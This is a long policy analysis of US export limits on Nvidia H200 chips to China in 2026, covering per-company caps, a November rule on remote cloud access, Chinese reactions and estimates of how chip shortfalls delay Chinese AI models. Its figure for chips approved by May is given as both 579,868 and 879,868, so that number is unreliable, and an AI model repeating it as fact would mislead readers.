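Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% chance of a figure between 150,000 and 600,000. He expected legal H200s to provide about 60% of the total, or 192,000 B300-equivalents (480,000 H200s).

Far fewer H200s had reached the mainland through approved imports by November, probably between 30,000 and 60,000. The next table uses those deliveries in the forecast and leaves the other two parts unchanged.

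| Source | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | With H200 deliveries to November |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | 12,000–24,000 |
| Domestic Ascend chips | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| **Total** | **320,000** | **140,000–152,000** |

The revised total is less than half of the forecast and close to the bottom of Grunewald's range. Legal H200s would make up 9% to 16% of the revised total.

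However, Grunewald was forecasting what Chinese companies would own, and some H200s in Hong Kong already belonged to Chinese buyers or their intermediaries. Nvidia had sold roughly 120,000 H200s altogether, equivalent to 48,000 B300s. Counting all of them raises the total to about 176,000 B300-equivalents, although chips that stay in Hong Kong add little to a company's computing power. Grunewald expected the full 320,000 to be enough to train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once, while the revised totals would be enough for about three.

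The largest uncertainty is now Huawei's production. Again counting every H200 that Nvidia sold, the total would be about 158,000 B300-equivalents if Huawei's production were at the bottom of the institute's range, and about 256,000 if it were at the top. Smuggling may also have increased when the legal chips did not arrive.

### Remote access

A Chinese company can avoid both the cap and China's import limits by renting chips in another country, because it doesn't own the chips or bring them into China. For example, engineers in Beijing can send their data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

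US export law did not treat renting out computing power through the cloud as an export. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover such sales, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that remote access had no limit per customer, even for Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could therefore rent better chips than they were allowed to buy, and more of them.

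ByteDance appears to have done so on a very large scale. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer, and that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That would be more than eight times the computing power of the 75,000 H200s that BIS licensed for ByteDance, and about 40% of Colossus 2's. The cluster may have ended up smaller than projected.

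The Institute for Progress expected China's remote access to computing power to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China's total would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, so rented chips would make up about a third of the 2027 total and 43% of the growth. The institute used its findings to argue for tighter controls on cloud access, smuggling and legal sales.

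The forecast for Chinese-designed chips is harder to accept. The institute expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about 3.1 million for Chinese designs. Huawei would need nearly eight years to make that many at the highest rate the institute estimated for 2026. The forecast seems to assume very fast growth in Chinese production. If production grows more slowly, remote access could make up more than a third of the total.

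Rhodium Group also found that China relies heavily on chips that the United States could cut off. It estimated that enforcing controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdrawing the H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that remote access, smuggling and H200 purchases would otherwise supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

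#### The rule of 16 November

The United States moved to restrict remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026, when BIS issued a new rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two new licence requirements.

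The first depends on who will use the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is based there, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would count as Chinese. An H200 provides about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 1% of one company's cap. It would take at most about 300 B300s to reach it.

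A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work between sites, because the limit also applies across linked data centres that share resources as one system. An operator also cannot import chips for other customers and later rent them to a Chinese company, because the rule covers changes in use after the original export.

The second requirement depends on where the chips are going. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials think diversion is likely. Buyers based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company could still bring chips into Malaysia for a local bank without a licence. If it wanted to rent 1,000 B300s there to Alibaba, the first requirement would apply.

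Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions". The rule also includes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, so operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may still face enforcement.

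The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). ByteDance, which uses such systems to choose videos for TikTok's users, might be able to keep some of its rented chips for that purpose. US officials would find it hard to tell from outside, though, whether a cluster was ranking videos or training a chatbot.

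The rule could also affect China's domestic chips, because it makes it harder for foreign factories to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This should help close the route through which Huawei had Ascend chips made abroad.

How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how well it detects evasion. A data centre operator has to know who ultimately owns its customers, but a Chinese company could rent through intermediaries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, had called for stricter checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent chips.

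#### How Tencent, Alibaba and Beijing responded

Tencent expects the rule to affect training much more than inference. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Martin Lau expected delays in training Tencent's next models and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He also predicted that US controls would speed up Chinese chip development, according to Ganglani.

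Tencent has the money to replace the lost capacity if it can find chips to buy. Its capital spending in the July–September quarter was $12.2 billion, more than six times what it spent a year earlier. That would pay for about 450,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

Alibaba was more worried about its cloud business. Wu said that the rule would affect products and services in 2027 and that annual cloud growth could be between 30% and 45%, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. He expected growth to return to more than 50% in 2028 as T-Head made more domestic chips. *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the range as a possible cut and reports that Alibaba may also lower its long-term target for building computing capacity. Yicai Global instead describes the range as an unchanged target for the financial year starting in April.

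The rule also complicates Alibaba's plans abroad. The company had wanted to put H200s in Malaysia, where the January licensing terms were already an obstacle. To rent a large number of chips there, it would now also need a data centre operator with a licence.

The Chinese government objected the day after the announcement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

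Beijing could replace a little of the rented capacity by letting Chinese buyers and their intermediaries import the H200s they already own in Hong Kong. There are probably 40,000 to 90,000 of these chips, which together have 4% to 9% of the computing power that the institute estimated Chinese companies were renting in 2026.

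## Does a limit per company limit what China can build?

A per-company cap limits how many H200s one company can own. It does much less to limit the total number in China, and a company can use more than 75,000 by renting chips from another owner. In 2026, the Chinese government let so few H200s into the mainland that US limits had little effect.

### What each limit covers

An export limit can restrict the largest cluster in the country, one company's total computing power, or the country's total. The largest cluster determines how big a single training run can be. A company's total also affects how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve, and the country's total affects how many companies can do this at the same time.

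The table shows the maximum number of licensed chips that each policy would allow. It assumes that there is no sharing between buyers and that there are ten of them, the number of approved firms that Reuters reported in May.

| | One-million ceiling alone | With the cap discussed in March | With the cap as BIS applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster of one type of chip | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
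| One company's total | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| National total | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the national ceiling alone, one company could have bought a million H200s and built a cluster with about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2. The per-company cap prevents that. It also limits the national total, but only if few companies buy chips. Hawkins and King reported in March that the technology giants behind most of the applications would together get hundreds of thousands of chips at most.

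BIS weakened this indirect limit by giving buyers a separate allotment for each chipmaker. Seven companies with two allotments each could reach the national ceiling, which would take fourteen companies with one each.

Neither limit covers Chinese chips or chips that a company rents abroad. Tencent, for example, agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle data centres outside China, as Dina reported in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026). With its licences, that would have let Tencent use 250,000 American chips.

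### A company with two allotments

An allotment of AMD chips on top of its Nvidia chips increases how often a company can train a large model more than it increases the size of the company's largest training run.

If a company divided its computing power between experiments and final training runs as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, and had only H200s, it could use all of them for final training runs for 35 to 82 days a year. With 75,000 MI325Xs for experiments, that would rise to 81 to 191 days, enough for roughly one or two 90-day runs.

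### A company that rents out its allotment

Suppose that BIS licensed 75,000 H200s each to ByteDance and to a Chinese data-centre operator such as VNET. VNET's revenue grew 14.8% in the third quarter, mainly because of its wholesale business, according to Telecompaper's *Vnet revenues jump nearly 15% in Q3*. Wholesale customers usually rent space and power and install their own servers, so their chips would count toward their own allotments. But if VNET bought its 75,000 H200s and rented them to ByteDance, ByteDance could use 150,000 while owning only 75,000.

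The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows customers to rent the chips remotely and sets no limit on how many each can rent. But the exporter has to name the intended remote users, and BIS can refuse the licence if it objects to them. The operator also needs BIS's agreement to pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to customers not named in the licence. Buying the chips from VNET would be harder for ByteDance than renting them, because BIS reviews transfers within China under a presumption of denial.

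Renting VNET's chips would raise ByteDance's total but might not enlarge its largest cluster, since those chips could be hundreds of kilometres from its own. Renting would help a developer with no allotment more, because it could rent all 75,000 chips and train on the same scale as ByteDance.

Another obstacle is the cost of the chips, about $2 billion, which is more than VNET would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $442 million. VNET would probably need a large customer to commit in advance.

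### A national pool

The Chinese government wants to connect the country's data centres. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) describes an industry ministry plan to link computing resources regardless of who provides them or what technology they use. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, continues the project. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the project is meant to pool computing power and send work to underused data centres.

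Officials have considered having two state telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, run the linked sites. Chinese vendors would have to supply at least 80% of the hardware and software, according to Quartz (2026). By September, the ministry could monitor computing power nationwide but was still building the network, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

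This kind of network mostly helps with small jobs. An operator can send a thousand separate jobs to a thousand idle servers fairly easily, but a large training run needs all its servers to work together. For large training runs, the ministry is planning individual clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. In mid-2026, 52 Chinese computing centres already had more than 10,000 chips each.

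The ministry wants the new infrastructure to work with Chinese processors. The US cap does not cover these chips, but they are weaker than H200s. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips would match 75,000 H200s only if each chip were at least three-quarters as fast.

China's government could also try to pool the H200s that BIS licensed to different companies. Together, the 579,868 Nvidia chips approved by May would have about 39% of the computing power of Colossus 2. But so few had reached the mainland through approved imports by November that all of them combined would have been fewer than one company's full allotment.

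### Training one model at several sites

If the pooled chips stayed in different cities, the network between them would limit how well they could train a single model. Chips in the same server exchange results at every layer of the model, many times per batch of text. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Guangzhou, which is too slow for such frequent exchanges. Developers can instead keep a full copy of the model at each site and split each batch between the sites. The sites then exchange only the parameter changes they calculate, at the end of each batch.

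Two sites training one model together would have to exchange a lot of data. The enlarged version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro that a single site with 75,000 H200s could train in 90 days would have about 7.2 trillion parameters in total. That site would need about 14 seconds per batch. Two such sites could do the arithmetic in 7 seconds, but each would then have to send the other 14.4 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter.

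| Speed of the link (terabits per second) | Time to exchange results (seconds) | Total time per batch (seconds) | Training speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 122 | 0.1 times |
| 10 | 12 | 19 | 0.8 times |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 1.7 times |

If the sites finished computing before sending their results, the second site would speed up training only if the link carried more than about 16.5 terabits per second. The sites could save some time by sending early results while computing the rest. If they did this perfectly, the 10-terabit link would make training about 1.2 times as fast as on one site.

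Large companies have built networks fast enough to train one model across several data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, this way, and Microsoft designed the network between its Fairwater sites for the same purpose.

Developers with slower links can exchange results less often. If each site worked alone for 100 batches at a time, the pair would be about 1.7 times as fast as one site, even with the 1-terabit link. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same text.

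In small tests in 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on chips in several countries. The model in the example above is about 700 times larger, so it is unclear how much model quality a Chinese developer would lose by using the method.

A national pool would also contain different kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* lists mixed hardware as one of the main hurdles, along with network delays. If the second site had chips half as fast as H200s, the developer would have to give it a third of each batch so that both sites finished together. Together, the sites could train at most 1.5 times as fast as the H200 site alone, and engineers would need training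 software that worked on both kinds of chips.

### The arguments over selling H200s

Officials began discussing the per-company cap after Trump had decided to allow H200 sales. They added it and other conditions to limit the harm many of them expected from the sales.

#### Limiting the volume

Some officials considered volume the most important constraint, according to Hawkins and King. One advantage of limiting volume is that BIS can count chips before they leave the United States, whereas it can hardly check how Chinese companies later use them. The ceiling of one million chips was more than many officials wanted, but far less than Nvidia had first proposed.

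The main weakness of the per-company cap is that it limits only one source of computing power. Chinese companies were expected to rent computing power equivalent to about a million H100s abroad in 2026, as much as all the H200s allowed under the national ceiling would provide.

The limit is not written in any regulation, so it also depends on the officials who apply it. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to approve H200 exports quickly, sometimes over the objections of other departments. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve several agencies. The report, from November, dates the pressure to "recent months", so the licence records, which end in May, cannot show whether the 75,000 limit stayed in place.

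#### Refusing all sales

Critics inside and outside the administration argued that H200 exports would help China build and use better AI without benefiting the United States. China's shortage of computing power supports the first part of that argument, because each H200 that arrived helped reduce the shortage. Beijing allowed some imports in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

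The criticism in Congress came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration's approach "has put our national security and technology edge at risk", Inquisitr reports. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, and Mast said in a statement from Crawford's committee that export controls had strengthened the American lead. They accused China of trying to catch up through smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and wanted to end China's access to American technology.

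Nvidia replied that the licensing process had taken more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the market. The sales figures support both, but the volumes were small largely because of Beijing. The Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May would have exceeded even the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

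#### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia

Nvidia argued that H200 sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of the revenue and developers it needs to compete worldwide. Lutnick said in January that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded Trump that the sales would be good for the United States. Lutnick added that plenty of people disagreed. Kessler made a similar case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

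Software is the best reason to take this argument seriously. Developers who use Nvidia chips write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To switch to Huawei's chips, they would have to adapt that code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Each company that switches helps find faults and build tools that make switching easier for the next one.

The cap works against this strategy. A company that wants 150,000 H200s and can buy only 75,000 has to get the rest of its chips elsewhere, and Huawei is an obvious alternative. Nvidia complained at times that the export conditions were onerous enough to discourage Chinese buyers altogether. H200 sales also probably would not have taken much revenue from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei's output depended on scarce memory and it could probably have sold every chip it made.

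Chinese officials restricted H200 imports partly to protect domestic chipmakers, which suggests that they, like Nvidia, expected large sales to hurt Huawei. But the restrictions also kept sales too small to have that effect. By mid-January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). By August, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

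#### Huawei's competing systems

Trump approved the sales after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from allowing no exports to flooding the Chinese market with enough chips to overwhelm Huawei.

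The claim about Huawei is more plausible for whole systems than for single chips, because Huawei can link more of its weaker chips together. It is also more plausible for inference than for training, since Tencent says it can run its cloud business on a fairly small number of Chinese chips. The high prices of Nvidia servers in mainland China are evidence against the claim for training.

Comparable performance would also not mean comparable supply, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 was worth only a few companies' allotments of H200s.

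## What would the cap mean for the gap between US and Chinese AI?

In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best public US models, depending on the measure. If Beijing had let companies import everything they ordered, the per-company cap would have delayed a large buyer's progress in training by two weeks to four months, depending on how many other chips it could use. The cap would have affected serving users more directly, because half as many H200s can serve about half as many people.

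### The gap in late 2026

Most published measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to the US-China gap. It could overstate the gap if a Chinese developer has a closed model that is better than China's open-weight ones.

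*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

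The gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. Its score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Two government institutes, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro (2026) found a longer gap.

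The table adds results from three kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers cybersecurity, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

| Source | Model | Skills tested | Date in 2026 | Gap in months |
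|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December | 3 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | September | 7 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Long tasks | September | 4.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | July | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | July | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | July | 4–7 |
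| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General | May | 4 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | General | May | 8 |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity has fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

#### Public and private tests

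DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind the best US models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI included PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, the scores were much closer, at 90% and 96%. Public tests can overstate a model's ability because developers can train for them, and the questions sometimes end up in training data by accident.

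GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. It scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but both models scored at least 95% on three public mathematics tests, which are too easy to separate strong models. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

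V4-Pro also did badly on CAISI's public collection of hacking puzzles, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, so secrecy is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek did not include that test in its own report. Developers choose which results to publish and have good reason to choose the flattering ones.

#### Different skills

A model can be close to the leaders in general but far behind them in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its parameters in July, but it did much worse than the best US models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the US models. In another test, it failed in all 41 attempts to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models succeeded in an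 average of 20 of 41.

A gap in months also doesn't measure how much weaker a model is. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4-Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high. If V4-Pro had a 50% chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

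#### Release dates

The gap grows every day until the next Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither model had changed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had already unveiled the model on 23 October. Counting from that date, the gap was 52 days.

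Unreleased models probably make the real gap longer. US laboratories have stronger models than they sell to the public, and Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset part of the difference.

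### Turning chips into months

One way to judge a shortage of chips is to ask how long US developers took to grow their training compute by the same factor. If a company has one-kth of the computing power it would otherwise have, and the training compute of the largest models grows g-fold each year, the shortage is worth:

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that g is about 5, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At fivefold annual growth, a company with a fifth of a competitor's computing power is 12 months behind, and one with half is about five months behind.

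The table applies the formula to four comparisons. The last column also allows for better methods, which the formula leaves out.

| Comparison | k | Months if g = 4 | Months if g = 5 | Months if g = 6 | Months if g = 5 and methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 H200s instead of 150,000 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 10,000 instead of 75,000 | 7.5 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| 75,000 instead of the 948,950 chips in Alibaba's applications | 13 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 12 |
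| 75,000 instead of all of Colossus 2 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 14 |

The last column assumes that US developers' methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate Moonshot reported between K2 and K3. A year of progress is then equivalent to using 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 times as much computing power with the old methods. A company with half the chips but equally good methods would be about three months behind instead of five.

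Growth in training compute could also slow, and each chip shortage would then cause a longer delay. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training runs cannot grow twice as fast as the supply of chips forever. If g fell to 2.5 and methods stayed the same, halving an order would cause a delay of nine months, and a thirteenfold shortfall would cause a delay of almost three years.

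### Why the models are closer than the chips

The measured gap is much smaller than the formula predicts. Pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took roughly as much compute as pre-training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In pre-training compute, Moonshot was therefore about 40 months behind OpenAI in July 2026, but K3 was about three months behind the best public models on Raschka's index.

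Better methods account for some of this. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, then after 40 months a given amount of compute can do what once took about 20 times as much, so K3 should be much better than GPT-4. But US developers have improved their methods too, so efficiency can explain K3's closeness to the latest US models only if Moonshot gets more out of its chips than they do. Moonshot has a reason to try because its chips are scarce, and it can copy published ideas.

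#### Learning from US models

Another shortcut is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which takes very little computing power. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Suppose a developer collected a million answers averaging 10,000 tokens each. Training K3 on them once would take about 0.03% of the compute used in its pre-training, or 15 minutes on 20,000 H200s. Anthropic's chips would have done most of the computing when they generated the answers.

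The White House said in an April memorandum that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but don't match the original models' full performance. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. CAISI's results on private tests fit the White House's account, but a developer that trained for public tests without any distillation would get similar results.

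Distillation helps only a developer that is behind. It can narrow the gap a great deal, but a company needs its own research to get ahead of the model it is copying.

#### More from the same base model

Both leading Chinese models in the autumn measurements reused an existing base model, which is the product of pre-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Franzen. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from more training after pre-training. The two companies therefore improved their models without another large pre-training run.

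#### Other chips

H200 imports are also a poor guide to what Chinese developers can use, since Chinese companies own many other chips and rent more abroad.

US developers use only some of their chips to train any one model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions and some for experiments. A US company with 20 times as many chips as a Chinese rival may therefore use only a few times as much compute to train a model.

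### Where a shortage does more damage

#### Experiments and reinforcement learning

A company can protect its main training run by cutting back on experiments, but that slows its search for better methods. Suppose testing an idea takes 1,000 H200s for a week. A company could test 3,900 ideas a year with 75,000 chips. With 10,000, it could test only 520, and would have to rely more on its researchers' judgment about which ideas to try and on what other companies publish.

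Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of chips. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek's R1, 75,000 H200s could generate about 14 million attempts at problems per day, at 50,000 tokens each, and 10,000 could generate about 2 million. Recent Chinese gains came from this later part of training, so a shortage of chips for it could slow further improvements. Domestic chips could help, since generating attempts is a form of inference.

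A company without enough chips to serve its customers would also get less user feedback and less money for its next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using feedback from users directly in reinforcement learning, and argues that revenue drives further investment.

#### Agents and AI research

Agents increase the demand for chips because they can work for hours without waiting for a person to type. If each copy of R1 generated 50 tokens a second, 10,000 H200s could run only about 21,000 copies at once, compared with 160,000 on 75,000 chips. Both numbers would be lower for a larger model.

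The cap would matter most if agents do a growing share of AI research. A company would need chips both to run the agents and to run the experiments they design. Chinese developers would also start with weaker assistants if they used their own models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. None of the six models reliably met Epoch AI's standards, so a large effect may still be some way off.

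If agents do speed up research, the effects of a chip shortage could compound. A laboratory with more chips would find better methods sooner and use them to build better agents, which would help it find the next improvements faster. The formula cannot capture this because it treats growth as fixed. Distillation would counteract this by letting Chinese developers learn from each stronger US model they could use.

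#### What Chinese companies say

Tencent expected the remote-access rule to hurt mainly its training, while Alibaba worried more about its cloud business. Both were talking about losing rented chips, which suggests those chips mattered more to their plans than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. They were speaking to investors, so they had reason to play down the damage.

### Four cases

The next table estimates what a large buyer would gain in four cases: no H200s, actual deliveries, the 75,000 allowed under the cap, and a full order of 150,000. The full order is roughly what ByteDance and Alibaba told Nvidia they wanted.

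The gain in training depends on how much other computing power the company has, so the table shows two cases. One is a company with 20,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the cluster reportedly used for K3. The other is a company with 625,000, the projected size of ByteDance's largest rented cluster. The lower figure in each range allows for better methods. The last column shows how many tokens the H200s could process, compared with the traffic of ByteDance's Doubao in June.

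| Case | H200s | Training gain with 20,000 other chips | Training gain with 625,000 other chips | Share of Doubao's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No H200s | 0 | none | none | 0% |
| Deliveries by November | 10,000 | 2–3 months | less than a week | 0.5–2% |
| Full capped allotment | 75,000 | 7–12 months | 2–4 weeks | 4–18% |
| Full order | 150,000 | 10–16 months | 4–7 weeks | 7–36% |

These estimates are generous for training because they assume that a company could use its old and new chips together without losing speed. The months of computing power gained also cannot simply be subtracted from the measured gap. A company that gained ten months' worth would not overtake a US rival five months ahead if its researchers still depended on that rival's ideas and outputs.

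**No H200s.** The gap measured in late 2026 is close to what it would be without H200s, because Moonshot and Z.ai had both released the base models behind their autumn versions before the first sizeable licensed deliveries. Chinese developers were only three to seven months behind, but they could rent Nvidia chips abroad. If the new rule stops most of those rentals, the gap will probably widen, particularly for models that need a new pre-training run.

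The 30,000 to 60,000 H200s that had probably reached the mainland by November added only about 1% to 3% to the computing power available to Chinese companies. Nationally, that equals less than a week of growth in training compute. The chips could still matter to an individual company, because 10,000 H200s are enough for useful experiments or for reinforcement learning on an existing model. But that many would barely change how many users ByteDance could serve.

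If all 879,868 chips that BIS had licensed under the cap by May had arrived, they would have added between a fifth and two-fifths to China's computing power, which is worth about one to three months nationally. The added chips would probably have narrowed the gap with US AI, but not before 2027, because companies would have had to install them, train new models and test those models. The gain could have been larger if a company had rented its allotment to a strong developer with few chips of its own, such as Moonshot.

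The effect on inference would have been easier to notice, particularly at a company with less traffic than ByteDance. But Beijing wanted companies to use H200s for training, so they might have used few for inference.

Without the cap, a full order of 150,000 H200s would have given the company with few other chips three or four more months of training progress than the 75,000 allowed under the cap, and the company with many other chips two or three more weeks. Each company could also have served about twice as many users with its H200s.

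If all 3.4 million chips in the applications had arrived, China as a whole would have gained about three to seven months. This is an upper bound, since the applications probably include duplicates. The gain would have been similar to the whole measured gap, although US developers would still have had more computing power.

The cap would matter more if large companies lost access to the chips they rent. ByteDance would then be closer to the company in the table that has 20,000 other chips, for which the second 75,000 H200s are worth months instead of weeks.
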